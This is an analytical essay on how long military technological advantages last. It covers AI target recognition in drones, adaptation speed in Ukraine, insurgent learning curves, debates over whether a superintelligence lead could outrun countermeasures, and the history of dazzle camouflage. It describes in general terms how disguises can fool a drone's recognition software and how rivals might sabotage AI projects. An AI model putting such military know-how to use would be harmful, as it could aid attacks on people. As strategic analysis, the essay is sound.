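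How much the gap matters depends on the task. Suppose engineers train an image recogniser on 5 million labelled frames, the number in the Ukrainian defence ministry's collection. If the network needs 100 billion calculations to process one frame, training triples that, and the engineers run through the whole set a hundred times, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁰ calculations. One H100 chip performing 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would finish in about six days. Sharper images or a larger network could multiply the time by ten or more, but a small company could still afford the hardware.

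Colossus 2 is therefore almost irrelevant to the software on a cheap drone. It would give its owner an advantage in running large models for thousands of staff at once, or in testing huge numbers of designs in simulation. The lead in computing power is hard to copy, but it helps least with the weapons that armies now field in the largest numbers.

Labelled pictures from the front, which armies also need for retraining, are harder for outsiders to get. China can download a recognition model immediately, but it has no recent war of its own in which to film thousands of damaged and half-hidden vehicles. Russia does, so Ukraine's data gives Ukraine less of an edge over Russia. Integration is slow for everyone. Dotterrer, who thinks algorithms spread in weeks, agrees with the Gillis that adapting them to a particular military task depends on tacit knowledge.

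### Impossible to copy, easy to defeat

Gilli and Gilli distinguish how hard a weapon is to copy from how long it keeps working against an enemy. They write that a countermeasure only cancels the benefit the other side gets from its weapon. A country has to build ships and aircraft if it wants to control distant seas, but not if it only wants to keep such forces away. Serbia could not have built an F-117, but in 1999 it shot one down with a missile system from the 1960s.

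In the earlier example, the rival had to match all four steps to destroy as many vehicles as the original force, but an enemy that wants to defeat the force needs to disrupt only one. If a disguise cuts the share of vehicles that the software identifies from 90 to 20 percent, the force destroys about 15 of every 100 vehicles instead of 66, even though its sensors, communications and drones work as well as before.

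Complexity can make a system hard to copy without making it hard to defeat. It may even help the defender, because it leaves more places for something to go wrong. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's concealment from radar. In the online magazine War on the Rocks, the Gillis warned that tiny flaws can also expose unmanned aircraft to countermeasures.

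Some weapons, such as the fibre-optic drones that both armies in Ukraine can build, are easy to copy and hard to counter. Once both sides have them, neither has much of an advantage, but the drones keep destroying vehicles.

A captured AI drone could help an enemy find ways to fool its recognition software more easily than it could help them copy that software. Engineers could test a disguise by covering a truck with it, pointing the drone's camera at the truck and checking whether the software still marks it. Making a copy would take thousands of varied pictures, a training run and a drone of their own to run the new software on.

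## The view that the faster learner wins

If an enemy captures a drone and finds a disguise that fools its software, that version of the drone loses much of its value. Its makers can respond with new versions. Some analysts conclude that the lasting advantage goes to the side that adapts faster, whichever side has the better weapons at the start. Clark, Crone and Patt take this view in *The Quick and the Dead*, a March 2026 report from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. They argue that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with superior firepower.

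They call their method adaptation in contact and describe it as a three-step loop that a military runs all the time, without waiting for a crisis. Combat and intelligence work produce data about the enemy. Engineers and officers use the data to develop new tactics, software and equipment settings. The force then checks the changes and sends them to its units before the enemy can react.

Clark and colleagues compare two earlier changes in warfare. The United States had guided weapons and data networks before its rivals did, and used them to great effect against Iraq in 1991. Railways and telegraphs had reached every major power by the late nineteenth century, but only Prussia built the organisation to exploit them in war, which let its armies gather faster than its opponents could react. Clark and colleagues expect AI, cloud computing and cheap sensors to follow the railway pattern, because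 they are available worldwide.

The comparison is slightly oversimplified, because when Prussia beat Austria in 1866, its infantry also had a rifle that fired several times as fast as the Austrian one. Other powers later copied Prussia's general staff and railway planning, so an advantage in organisation can run out too, though this one lasted decades.

Proponents' main recent example is Ukraine's naval drones. Teams of operators and engineers used data from each attack to change the drones' hulls, weapons and degree of autonomy. With a small force, Ukraine kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports. Ukrainian missiles also contributed, sinking the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022, six months before the first large naval drone attack.

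### Deciding faster and changing faster

Much military writing about speed goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and colonel. Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. A pilot who gets through the loop faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, traces the idea's history in his 2025 speech *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*. Boyd introduced the loop in a 1977 briefing and had a mature version a year later, and the US Marine Corps drew on it for its 1989 manual *Warfighting*.

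Clark and colleagues have a different kind of speed in mind, which is how quickly a force makes changes between fights. They think only the ability to make such changes gives a durable advantage, because an enemy countermeasure can undo a brilliant tactical decision in an instant. Suppose a drone crew finds its radio channel jammed. If the crew decides faster during the fight and changes channel in two seconds instead of ten, it may save that drone. If engineers then use the crew's report to give every drone a radio that changes channel by itself, the whole force will fight differently next time.

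AI can speed up decisions without speeding up changes to equipment. Software that ranks targets helps a commander decide faster, but a unit that needs a new radio still has to wait for it. Without a way to field changes quickly, Clark and colleagues write, AI "simply thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks". In the truck example, software did not speed up the fitting of screens.

### How much speed is worth

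Clark and colleagues say they have demonstrated their claim analytically. How much it matters in practice depends on how much extra firepower a given gain in speed can offset. A separate, invented model gives a rough idea, though it is much simpler than a real war.

Army A needs twelve weeks to field a new weapon or a countermeasure, and army B needs four. When A fields a weapon, B counters it after four weeks, and A then takes twelve weeks to field a replacement. A therefore has a working weapon for four weeks in every sixteen. B's weapons last twelve weeks each, because A is slow to counter them, and B replaces them in four. B has a working weapon for twelve weeks in every sixteen. In general:

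share of time with an advantage = enemy's cycle ÷ (own cycle + enemy's cycle)

In this model, the faster army, B, has a working weapon three times as often as A. That makes up for B's weaker weapons unless A's do more than three times as much damage while they work. If A's do five times as much, A comes out ahead.

If both armies halve their cycles, to six weeks and two, the shares stay the same, so neither gains from learning twice as fast. Something like this may have happened in Ukraine. In From the Crow's Nest's *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, a podcast episode from April 2026, Clark said the war had reached a stalemate partly because the Russians had also started to adapt. This casts doubt on the promise of a decisive victory, unless one side can stay faster than the other for a long time.

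*Beyond the Battlefield* describes a more elaborate simulation of the same war, in which the side that adapted fastest in protecting and repairing vital infrastructure gained the long-term advantage. This shows that the idea is coherent, but the result depends on how the modellers represented learning.

The invented model also assumes that A waits for B's countermeasure before starting work on its next weapon. A rich army doesn't have to wait. With three teams starting four weeks apart, A could field a new weapon every four weeks, just as the previous one stopped working. It would then always have an advantage, even though each weapon still took twelve weeks to develop. Money can make up for slow development this way, but only if A can predict twelve weeks ahead what will work. Clark and colleagues doubt that American planners can still make such predictions, and their case for speed depends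 heavily on that doubt.

### Why large armies learn slowly

The Hudson report names three institutional barriers in the American forces. The people who fight are separate from the people who buy their equipment. Legal and organisational walls divide intelligence agencies from military operations. The budget depends on predictions of future needs rather than current ones. Together these barriers add weeks for reviews of classified material, months for moving money and years for approving programmes.

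Clark said in the podcast that these procedures made sense during the Cold War, when a major weapon often took 20 years or more to build and careful checks against waste and bad choices added little to the total time. Under the same system, officials now must predict what they'll need for a budget that takes effect three years later.

The report's remedy is a set of "digital rails": channels that carry raw battlefield data to engineers, simulations that test proposed changes, and secure links that deliver approved updates to the front within hours. Clark and colleagues want several such systems, each running at its own pace, so that slow programmes don't hold up fast ones. Clark stressed testing in particular, because producing ideas faster doesn't help if engineers still have to wait for a test range. Simulated tests would shorten the wait, although a simulation can only include enemy behaviour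 that its builders have thought of.

Whether an army at peace can learn this way is less clear. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how Ukraine does it. Donors pay for urgent equipment within days, developers work close to the units and send out updates under fire, and small firms, volunteers and soldiers operate almost as one organisation. Ruzic argues that other armies can borrow parts of this, such as placing engineers with combat units, but can't reproduce all of it, because only a threat to the country's survival makes people accept the personal risks and relaxed rules involved.

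Clark answers that armies can learn from encounters short of full-scale war. When the Houthis in Yemen began firing at ships, American forces at first used up many expensive missiles in defence, but later they used more guns, electronic warfare and cheaper weapons. Clark also sees Chinese manoeuvres that stop short of combat as chances to study how China's forces operate. But he recommends using the same encounters to mislead China about how the United States would fight, and China can mislead the United States in the same way.

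### Learning from other people's wars

A country can also learn from an ally's fighting. In *Adaptation War*, a 2025 report for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Ryan argues that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea now form a learning bloc. They have no formal alliance, but their agreements and partnerships allow each to draw on the others' lessons. Ryan's interviews with senior Ukrainian officers suggest that where the Russians don't innovate, they are quick to follow others who do. Ukraine also shares lessons with its Western partners.

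If Ryan is right, a weapon can begin to lose its advantage before its owner goes to war. Suppose the United States supplies Ukraine with a guided missile and Russia learns to jam it. If Russia passes the method to China, the work of noticing the problem, diagnosing it and finding an answer will be done before any war over Taiwan begins. China would still have to build the jammers and train their crews, but it could do so in peacetime.

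Weapons do move between these countries. Russia bought Shahed attack drones from Iran in 2022, then began making and modifying them itself. Knowledge of how to fight is harder to pass on, because much of it is tacit and lessons from the land war in Ukraine may not apply to a war at sea. Ryan therefore recommends that the Pentagon set up ways to adapt lessons from Ukraine for the Pacific, and China would presumably need to do the same. In a shorter paper, also called *Adaptation War*, Ryan adds that learning cultures differ between the bloc's countries and institutions, and that outsiders are unlikely ever to see everything the bloc is doing. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the shared knowledge these countries use.

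### A good enough model in the right place

An army may learn something quickly and still fail to use it. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue that armies should compete for what they call analytic superiority, the ability to collect data, build models from it and use those models in military systems while preventing the enemy from doing the same. Robert Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman is a strategist at the US National Security Agency.

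One of their examples, which needed no computer, is the "Tizzy angle", a simple geometric rule that British controllers used in the Second World War to send fighters towards German bombers. The controller drew a line between the two aircraft and gave the fighter a course that mirrored the bomber's, so that their paths met at the tip of a triangle. When the controllers knew the bomber's altitude, about 90 percent of interceptions succeeded, and the rule saved several minutes each time.

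Grossman and Goldman's modern case is terminal guidance. The software compares the patch of the image that the pilot has marked with patches in later frames, scores how likely each is to show the same object, and steers towards the best match. Expensive weapons have used such techniques since the 1970s. Ukraine's achievement was to put them into cheap drones when jamming made them valuable. They conclude that an army needs a model that is good enough, not necessarily the latest, and people who understand the data well and can get the model into service.

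They advise armies to look for improvements in data, models, computing infrastructure and operations. In each area, an army can try something new, do the existing work better or do it faster. In Iraq in 2007, for example, the National Security Agency began to process intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from raids inside the country. This cut the time needed to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. An army can also attack the enemy in the same four areas, for instance by corrupting its data.

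This is practical advice, but it is a weak theory of victory. The definition of analytic superiority covers collecting, building, deploying and disrupting, so a historian could credit the winner of almost any modern war with it. The theory can be tested only if someone measures both sides' abilities before the outcome is known.

### A formula for escalation

One group of researchers did try to measure relative learning. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied how quickly insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq stepped up their killing of foreign soldiers. They took records of military deaths from a public website, sorted them by province and marked each day on which an attack killed at least one soldier. Then they measured the gaps between these fatal days. In many provinces the gaps shrank roughly according to a formula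 that researchers also use to describe how factory workers get faster with practice:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(1) is the length of the first gap in days, T(n) is the length of the nth gap, and b measures how quickly the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days, the tenth is about 32 and the hundredth is 10. If b is 0, every gap is 100 days, and if b is negative, the gaps grow.

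Johnson and colleagues interpret b as the result of a race and call the insurgents the Red Queen, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. If the army counters every new insurgent method immediately, the insurgents never build up a lead, and b is close to 0. If the army doesn't respond at all, their lead grows steadily and b is about 1. On this reading, b reflects how fast the insurgents learn relative to the army, so two fast learners can produce the same b as two slow ones. Johnson and colleagues later published a version in *Science* that extended the pattern to terrorist groups worldwide.

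However, luck alone can produce a b of 0.5. In the researchers' own model, a coin toss decides whether the insurgents' lead grows or shrinks by one at each step. After n tosses, the typical size of the lead is the square root of n. If attacks become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the time between them is inversely proportional to the square root of n, which is the formula with b at 0.5. The values of b for real provinces were scattered around 0.5. The sample was also selective, because only about half of all provinces had enough fatal days for the researchers to fit a curve, which excluded most of those where the army had kept the insurgents down.

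Johnson and colleagues found a further pattern in Afghanistan, that b was larger where the first gap was longer:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀ T(1) − 1.25

They used it to predict later fatal days from the first two. By this rule, a first gap of 100 days gives a b of 0.57, and a first gap of 30 days gives 0.09. Both curves, like those for any other starting value, reach about 24 days near the thirteenth gap. The curves would also tend to meet like this if the provinces had gaps of similar average length, whether or not anyone was learning.

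The pattern can also break, and the formula can't be used to predict when it will. In Iraq, the gaps began to lengthen and b turned negative around the time the United States sent extra troops.

Fatal attacks are also a small and unusual part of an insurgency. According to *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, the study counted 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, while insurgents had planted at least 21,000 bombs that went off or troops found. The model also leaves out civilians, whose support both sides were competing for.

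A simpler explanation for the shrinking gaps is that the groups grow. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) examined attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and found that groups struck more often as they gained members and experience, and that attacks in turn helped them grow. A group could therefore attack more often without improving its methods. Brian Tivnan, one of Johnson's co-authors, told Live Science in *Deadly Dance Between Taliban and U.S. Forces Mirrors Predator and Prey Evolution* that the team had not identified causes and effects. The formula describes how some insurgencies escalated, but it is poor evidence that faster learning wins wars between armies that both keep changing their weapons.

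### When faster learning backfires

Troops need time to learn each new weapon, and that time doesn't shrink just because weapons change more often. Suppose that armies A and B each lose the first week of a new weapon's useful life to training, and that A takes twelve weeks to counter a new weapon while B takes four. A then has an effective weapon for three weeks in sixteen, and B for eleven. If both armies become four times as fast, B counters each of A's weapons after one week, which A has spent on training, so A, the slower army, loses its advantage altogether. B's share also falls, from about two-thirds of the time to half.

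Spare parts and repairs cause similar trouble when no two batches of equipment are alike. Clark accepts this and proposes that most units keep common equipment and training, while smaller forces in each region use fast-changing systems, with contractors handling much of the upkeep. Software updates that leave the crew's job unchanged should cost much less, which is one reason retraining a target recogniser looks attractive.

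A fast learner can also learn the wrong thing. Suppose enemy convoys travel at night on 70 percent of days, chosen at random, and a drone unit decides each day whether to fit night cameras. If it always fits them, it is right 70 percent of the time. If it prepares for whatever the enemy did the day before, it is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An enemy that notices this habit can alternate between day and night travel, and the unit will then be wrong every time.

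Armies can make this mistake on a larger scale. Ryan points out that the US Army adapted well to the prospect of a war in Central Europe and used the resulting tactics to beat Iraq in 1991. After capturing Baghdad in 2003, it was slow to recognise that circumstances had changed.

Ryan also proposes deliberately causing such failures in an enemy, which he calls counter-adaptation. An army can hide its real methods, feed the enemy false lessons or exploit an existing weakness, such as the Russian army's habit of punishing officers who report failure. An enemy that changes its equipment after every encounter would be especially easy to mislead. It could protect itself by waiting for more evidence before each change, but that would lengthen its adaptation cycle.

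## The view that a large AI lead could outrun countermeasures, and where the views part

In the earlier model of two armies, the faster one has a working weapon three-quarters of the time. If it cut its cycle from four weeks to one day while its rival still needed twelve weeks, it would have a working weapon 99 percent of the time. Some writers on advanced AI expect roughly this kind of lead. They think AI systems will do the research behind new weapons, and that the first country to have such systems could field new measures faster than any rival could counter the old ones.

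Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a large AI lead could outrun countermeasures in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The chapter is about superintelligence, or AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers completing a century of military progress in less than a decade.

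Aschenbrenner's main comparison is with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

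A simple formula connects a lead in AI with a lead in weapons research. If the leader's research runs s times as fast as its rival's for L years, then:

gap, in years of ordinary progress = L × (s − 1)

If a century of progress takes a decade, s is 10. A two-year lead then produces a gap of 18 years, close to the gap in the Gulf War. A one-year lead produces a gap of only nine years, and a three-month lead, the estimated distance between open-weight models and the best ones, produces a gap of just over two. For a three-month lead to produce a 20-year gap, research would have to run 81 times as fast.

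*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. It imagines 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. That is nominally equal to a million people, but the paper notes that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Some of the resulting weapons, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a rival's power grid, might subdue the rival without affecting its nuclear deterrent. Others, such as sensors that reveal every submarine, might cancel the deterrent.

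RAND's Jim Mitre calls such an invention a wonder weapon in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, which drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that one cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to respond with its own. He presents this as a possibility to plan for, not a forecast.

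The conclusion that a large AI lead could outrun countermeasures depends on four premises:

1. AI greatly speeds up weapons research.
2. The leader quickly turns new designs into fielded weapons.
3. Rivals can't see or copy the change in time.
4. Rivals don't stop it by acting first.

If the four premises were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only 24 percent. But they aren't independent, because a leader that has to build factories before it can field weapons gives its rivals more to observe and more time to act than one that can field them within weeks.

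### Faster research

The most direct evidence on AI-assisted research comes from AI companies' measurements of their own work. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. In *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Jungco (2026) puts the figure at 3.1 agent-workdays in mid-August, but cautions against treating the agents as three extra researchers. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

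OpenAI also announced that it had reached its earlier goal of building an automated research intern. According to Help Net Security, this means its system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Researchers often run several agents at once to write code and run experiments.

Even if AI did half the research work instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because people would still do the other half. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over 90 percent of the work. This is only a rough guide, since AI can also make people faster at the work they still do.

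AI research is also unusually easy to automate, because an agent can often test an idea by running some code and reading the score. A new warhead, by contrast, needs a test range, and a new drone has to fly in rain and through real jamming. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write that AI has so far advanced most on problems with clear right and wrong answers. They add that researchers have very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

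Experts disagree widely about how AI will affect science. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, whose goal is to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science by making flawed theories predict well enough that researchers keep using them.

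Pruet and colleagues also give a scenario to show why faster progress in even one field could matter. In it, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, so the field makes a century's worth of progress by 2040. At that point, the US Navy has not yet sent the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines on a first deployment, but the science is already 50 years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. A navy can update a submarine's software but can't easily change its hull. In this scenario, AI helps the side searching for submarines mainly because submarines take so long to replace.

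### From design to weapon

The Gulf War is weaker evidence for the second premise than it looks, because the coalition's advantage came from weapons it had already fielded rather than from designs it had yet to build. The American M1 tank entered service in 1980 and the F-117 in 1983, and crews had trained on them for years. The ground attack followed more than five weeks of bombing. Stephen Biddle has argued that Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions, let the coalition's technology do far more damage than it would have done to a skilled army.

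In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), a RAND reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, Mazarr expects AI to improve in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Many of the gains would also take years to appear, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the products.

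Aschenbrenner admits that there may be "many frictions", but expects robot factories to solve much of the production problem. He thinks economies might grow by tens of percent a year and the leader could build billions of drones. But at 30 percent a year, output takes almost nine years to grow tenfold, and only slightly more than doubles over a three-year lead. Military production can grow faster than the economy if a government converts existing factories. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, without AI. But this took four years, and America's enemies almost certainly noticed.

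Armies also have to learn to use what the factories make. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI is like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Mitre testified that the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first.

Cyberweapons largely avoid the production problem, which makes Mitre's example more plausible than a sudden fleet of new aircraft. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators of power and water systems sometimes leave software unpatched for years or decades. An attacker with far better AI could find many of the resulting weaknesses at once. But the attacker can't fully rehearse a strike on the real networks, and a partial failure would leave the victim able to retaliate. A victim can also disconnect some systems, as the Syrian army did when it put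 its messages on paper.

### What rivals can see, copy or stop

Rivals would probably notice a country building millions of drones, but Pruet and colleagues warn that they might find a discovery made inside a data centre almost impossible to detect. They give the example of public-key cryptography, now widely used to protect online messages, which the British agency GCHQ discovered and kept secret for years. Outside researchers later discovered the method independently. If two countries have similar AI, the second might rediscover the first's secret weapon design much sooner than that.

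Aschenbrenner warns that unless American labs improve their security, China could steal their main algorithms or even the trained models themselves. Distillation gives rivals another way to catch up. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the size of the gap matters more than who crosses some threshold a week earlier. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. But today's small gap could widen quickly if one country automates AI research before the other.

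The Gulf War was also a warning to other countries. Carter Malkasian, in a paper for NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes how Russia and China saw the war as a revolutionary advance and gradually began to adapt their forces. Countries that only watched the war had years to adapt, time that Iraq lacked during the fighting.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the fourth premise themselves. They think rivals would try to prevent the lead they describe as overwhelming. They expect a country that fears a rival's superintelligence to spy on the project and then sabotage it, covertly at first and, if that fails, perhaps by attacking data centres. They call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

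Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, and that neither would know exactly when to attack. This criticism indirectly supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because a leader whose rivals can't stop it is free to continue. Mazarr avoids that conclusion only because he expects the gains to be gradual.

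Data centres are nevertheless real targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Striking the territory of a nuclear power would be a much more serious step. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider a war over AGI unlikely. They think a country that already has AGI is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a rival is to attack to prevent one.

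Belief in a decisive lead could be dangerous even if the belief is wrong. In crisis exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop counters to fast-changing enemy forces. These measures could reduce what an enemy gains from a temporary lead, however fast its research advances.

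### When both sides have more of everything

Even if AI gives both sides far more weapons, the attacker may not keep the advantage. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. In both, growing investment by both sides favoured the attacker at first and the defender later. A larger attacking force can exploit more of the gaps in a thin defence, but few gaps remain once the defender has enough resources to cover nearly everything.

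Drones could follow the same pattern. Suppose a defender has 100 depots and enough interceptor drones to guard ten of them, while an attacker has enough drones to strike ten. Each side picks its depots at random, and an interceptor always protects its depot. On average, the attacker destroys nine depots. If both forces grow fivefold, the attacker strikes 50 depots and destroys an average of 25, because half the depots are unguarded. If the defender can guard 90 depots and the attacker can strike 90, the average falls back to nine.

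The balance changes twice even though the two forces remain equal in size, so an advantage for attack during the early growth doesn't show that drones will always favour it. But this pattern depends on the defender keeping up. If the attacker can strike 90 depots and the defender can guard only ten, the attacker destroys 81. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will permanently favour attackers, but it doesn't rule out a decisive advantage for a country whose forces grow much faster than its rival's.

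### Where the four views part

The views differ on how long past advantages lasted. Evidence that capable enemies usually found a good counter within months, even to the most complex weapons, would support Luttwak. Evidence that complex weapons such as stealth aircraft kept their edge for decades, while simpler ones lost it quickly, would strengthen the view that complexity protects an advantage. Clark and colleagues would gain support if the enemy's speed of response explained the length of an advantage better than the weapon's complexity did. Past cases can't settle Aschenbrenner's claim, because no country has yet let AI do most of its weapons research, but a case in which a capable rival had years to respond and still fell further behind would lend it some support.

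Target recognisers may also have a weakness that retraining can't remove. If cheap disguises keep fooling even the best models, most weapons that rely on them will be easy to counter, and a country with a large lead in AI will have the same problem as everyone else. If more battlefield images and larger models make the software much harder to fool, countries with good data, computing power and engineers could keep an edge, as the Gillis' argument implies. Or retraining may fix each weakness but leave new ones for the enemy to find, in which case the advantage would go to whichever side found and fixed them faster.

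Adaptation cycles of a few weeks in Ukraine would support Clark and colleagues only if the faster side also did better in battle. If both armies adapt quickly and neither gains much, the evidence fits Luttwak at least as well. It is also unclear what limits the speed of adaptation, which matters for Aschenbrenner's argument. Better AI could shorten the cycle dramatically if engineers spend most of that time designing a response, but a lead in research would help much less if armies spend it making parts and training crews.

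Finally, retraining could favour either the finder or the hider. As in the truck example, the finder has to collect pictures of each new disguise, while the hider has to make and fit it. If finders can retrain faster than hiders can change their disguises, that would support Clark's case for fast learning and remove one obstacle to Aschenbrenner's. If a hider can defeat each new model with a cheap printed sheet before even a finder with much better AI has gathered enough pictures, that would support Luttwak's view.

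## How long camouflage and sensors each held the upper hand

Armies have adapted their camouflage to enemy sensors since aircraft began photographing the trenches in the First World War. The table gives approximate dates for five rounds of this hider-finder competition.

| Measure | In use from | Answer | In use from | What the measure was still worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras on aircraft | 1914 | Nets, screens and paint | 1915 | Tracks and shadows still showed |
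| Submarine attack by periscope | 1914 | Dazzle paint | 1917 | Probably almost as much as before |
| Infrared photography | By 1941 | Paint that reflects infrared | Patent application in 1941, wide use later | Old paint and withered branches still showed |
| Thermal sights on tanks | 1979 | Nets that mask heat | Gradually over the following decades | Running engines still showed |
| Radar imaging from aircraft | 1960s | Metal reflectors and realistic decoys | 1991 at the latest | It still worked at night and through cloud |

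In the First World War, aerial photographs let staff officers compare the same field from one day to the next and spot new digging. The French army set up a camouflage section in 1915, and by 1917 thousands of women in France were painting guns for the British army. Others tied strips of dyed burlap into nets. A net could hide a gun, but not the path its crew wore in the grass or the scorched ground in front of the muzzle. Armies developed this countermeasure within about a year, but aerial photographs remained useful for the rest of the war.

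### Dazzle-painted ships

Paint can't reliably hide a ship, because the light, the weather and the colour of the sea keep changing. In 1917, when German submarines were sinking merchant ships at a disastrous rate, the British marine artist Norman Wilkinson proposed painting ships in bold, clashing shapes that would instead mislead submarine commanders about a ship's size and course. The navy tried the idea on a stores ship, the *Industry*, that May. Britain's merchant fleet adopted it in October, and more than 4,000 of its ships eventually carried dazzle, as the scheme became known. Each ship had its own pattern, so that the Germans couldn't learn to recognise a class of ship by its paint.

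A torpedo took almost a minute to travel a kilometre, so the commander had to aim ahead of the ship. How far ahead depended on the ship's speed and course:

sin(lead angle) = (ship's speed ÷ torpedo's speed) × sin(angle on the bow)

The angle on the bow is the angle between the ship's heading and a line from the ship to the submarine. It is 0 degrees for a ship heading straight at the submarine and 90 degrees for one broadside on. Suppose a freighter 100 metres long is a kilometre away, moving at 12 knots with an angle on the bow of 50 degrees, and the torpedo runs at 36 knots. The commander should aim 14.8 degrees ahead of the freighter. If the paint makes the angle look like 57 degrees, the commander aims 16.2 degrees ahead, and the torpedo still hits, about 26 metres forward of the ship's middle.

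Britain and the United States came to opposite conclusions about dazzle after the war, as Meese and Strong (2025) describe in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*. The British saw no clear evidence that it had ever confused the enemy. The Americans pointed out that they had lost only 1 percent of their dazzle-painted ships, but they didn't compare this with the losses of unpainted ones.

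Total shipping losses don't show whether dazzle paint worked either. German submarines hit 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918 (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024, *Dazzle camouflage*). Submarine activity roughly tripled in 1917, which probably explains the rise. Historians usually credit the later fall to convoys, which the Allies introduced in mid-1917, within months of the new paint.

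In 1918 the Admiralty compared ships painted in dazzle camouflage with ships that were not. Submarines attacked dazzle ships on 1.47 percent of their voyages and other ships on 1.12 percent. Of the ships that torpedoes hit, 43 percent of the dazzle ships sank, compared with 54 percent of the others. Size could partly explain both differences, because 38 percent of the dazzle ships were over 5,000 tons, compared with 13 percent of the others. A large ship is a more tempting target and can often survive more damage. To separate the effects of paint and size, the navy would have had to choose at random which ships to paint.

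Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a more direct test in 1919. Observers looked through a periscope at model ships in 12 dazzle designs and turned a dial to show each ship's heading. Some answers were wrong by as much as 60 degrees. Blodgett reported almost no errors for plain grey and black models, so dazzle appeared to work extremely well.

Meese and Strong, who work at Aston University in Birmingham, reanalysed the results and found two separate effects. People tend to see a ship as travelling more nearly parallel to the horizon than it really is, whatever its paint. Dazzle adds a twist that makes the bow seem to point further away from the observer. The two errors add up when the ship is approaching and partly cancel when it is heading away. In Blodgett's data, after cleaning, the average error was 31.4 degrees for approaching ships and 18.0 degrees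 for departing ones, so:

horizon effect = (31.4 + 18.0) ÷ 2 ≈ 25 degrees

twist = (31.4 − 18.0) ÷ 2 ≈ 7 degrees

The paper's summary puts the horizon effect slightly lower, at 19 to 23 degrees. The twist was small but probably real, since all 12 designs produced it in the same direction, which would happen by chance only once in 4,096 experiments. Meese and Strong checked Blodgett's surprising result for plain ships by showing people his original photographs and copies from which they had edited out the dazzle. The horizon effect appeared in both.

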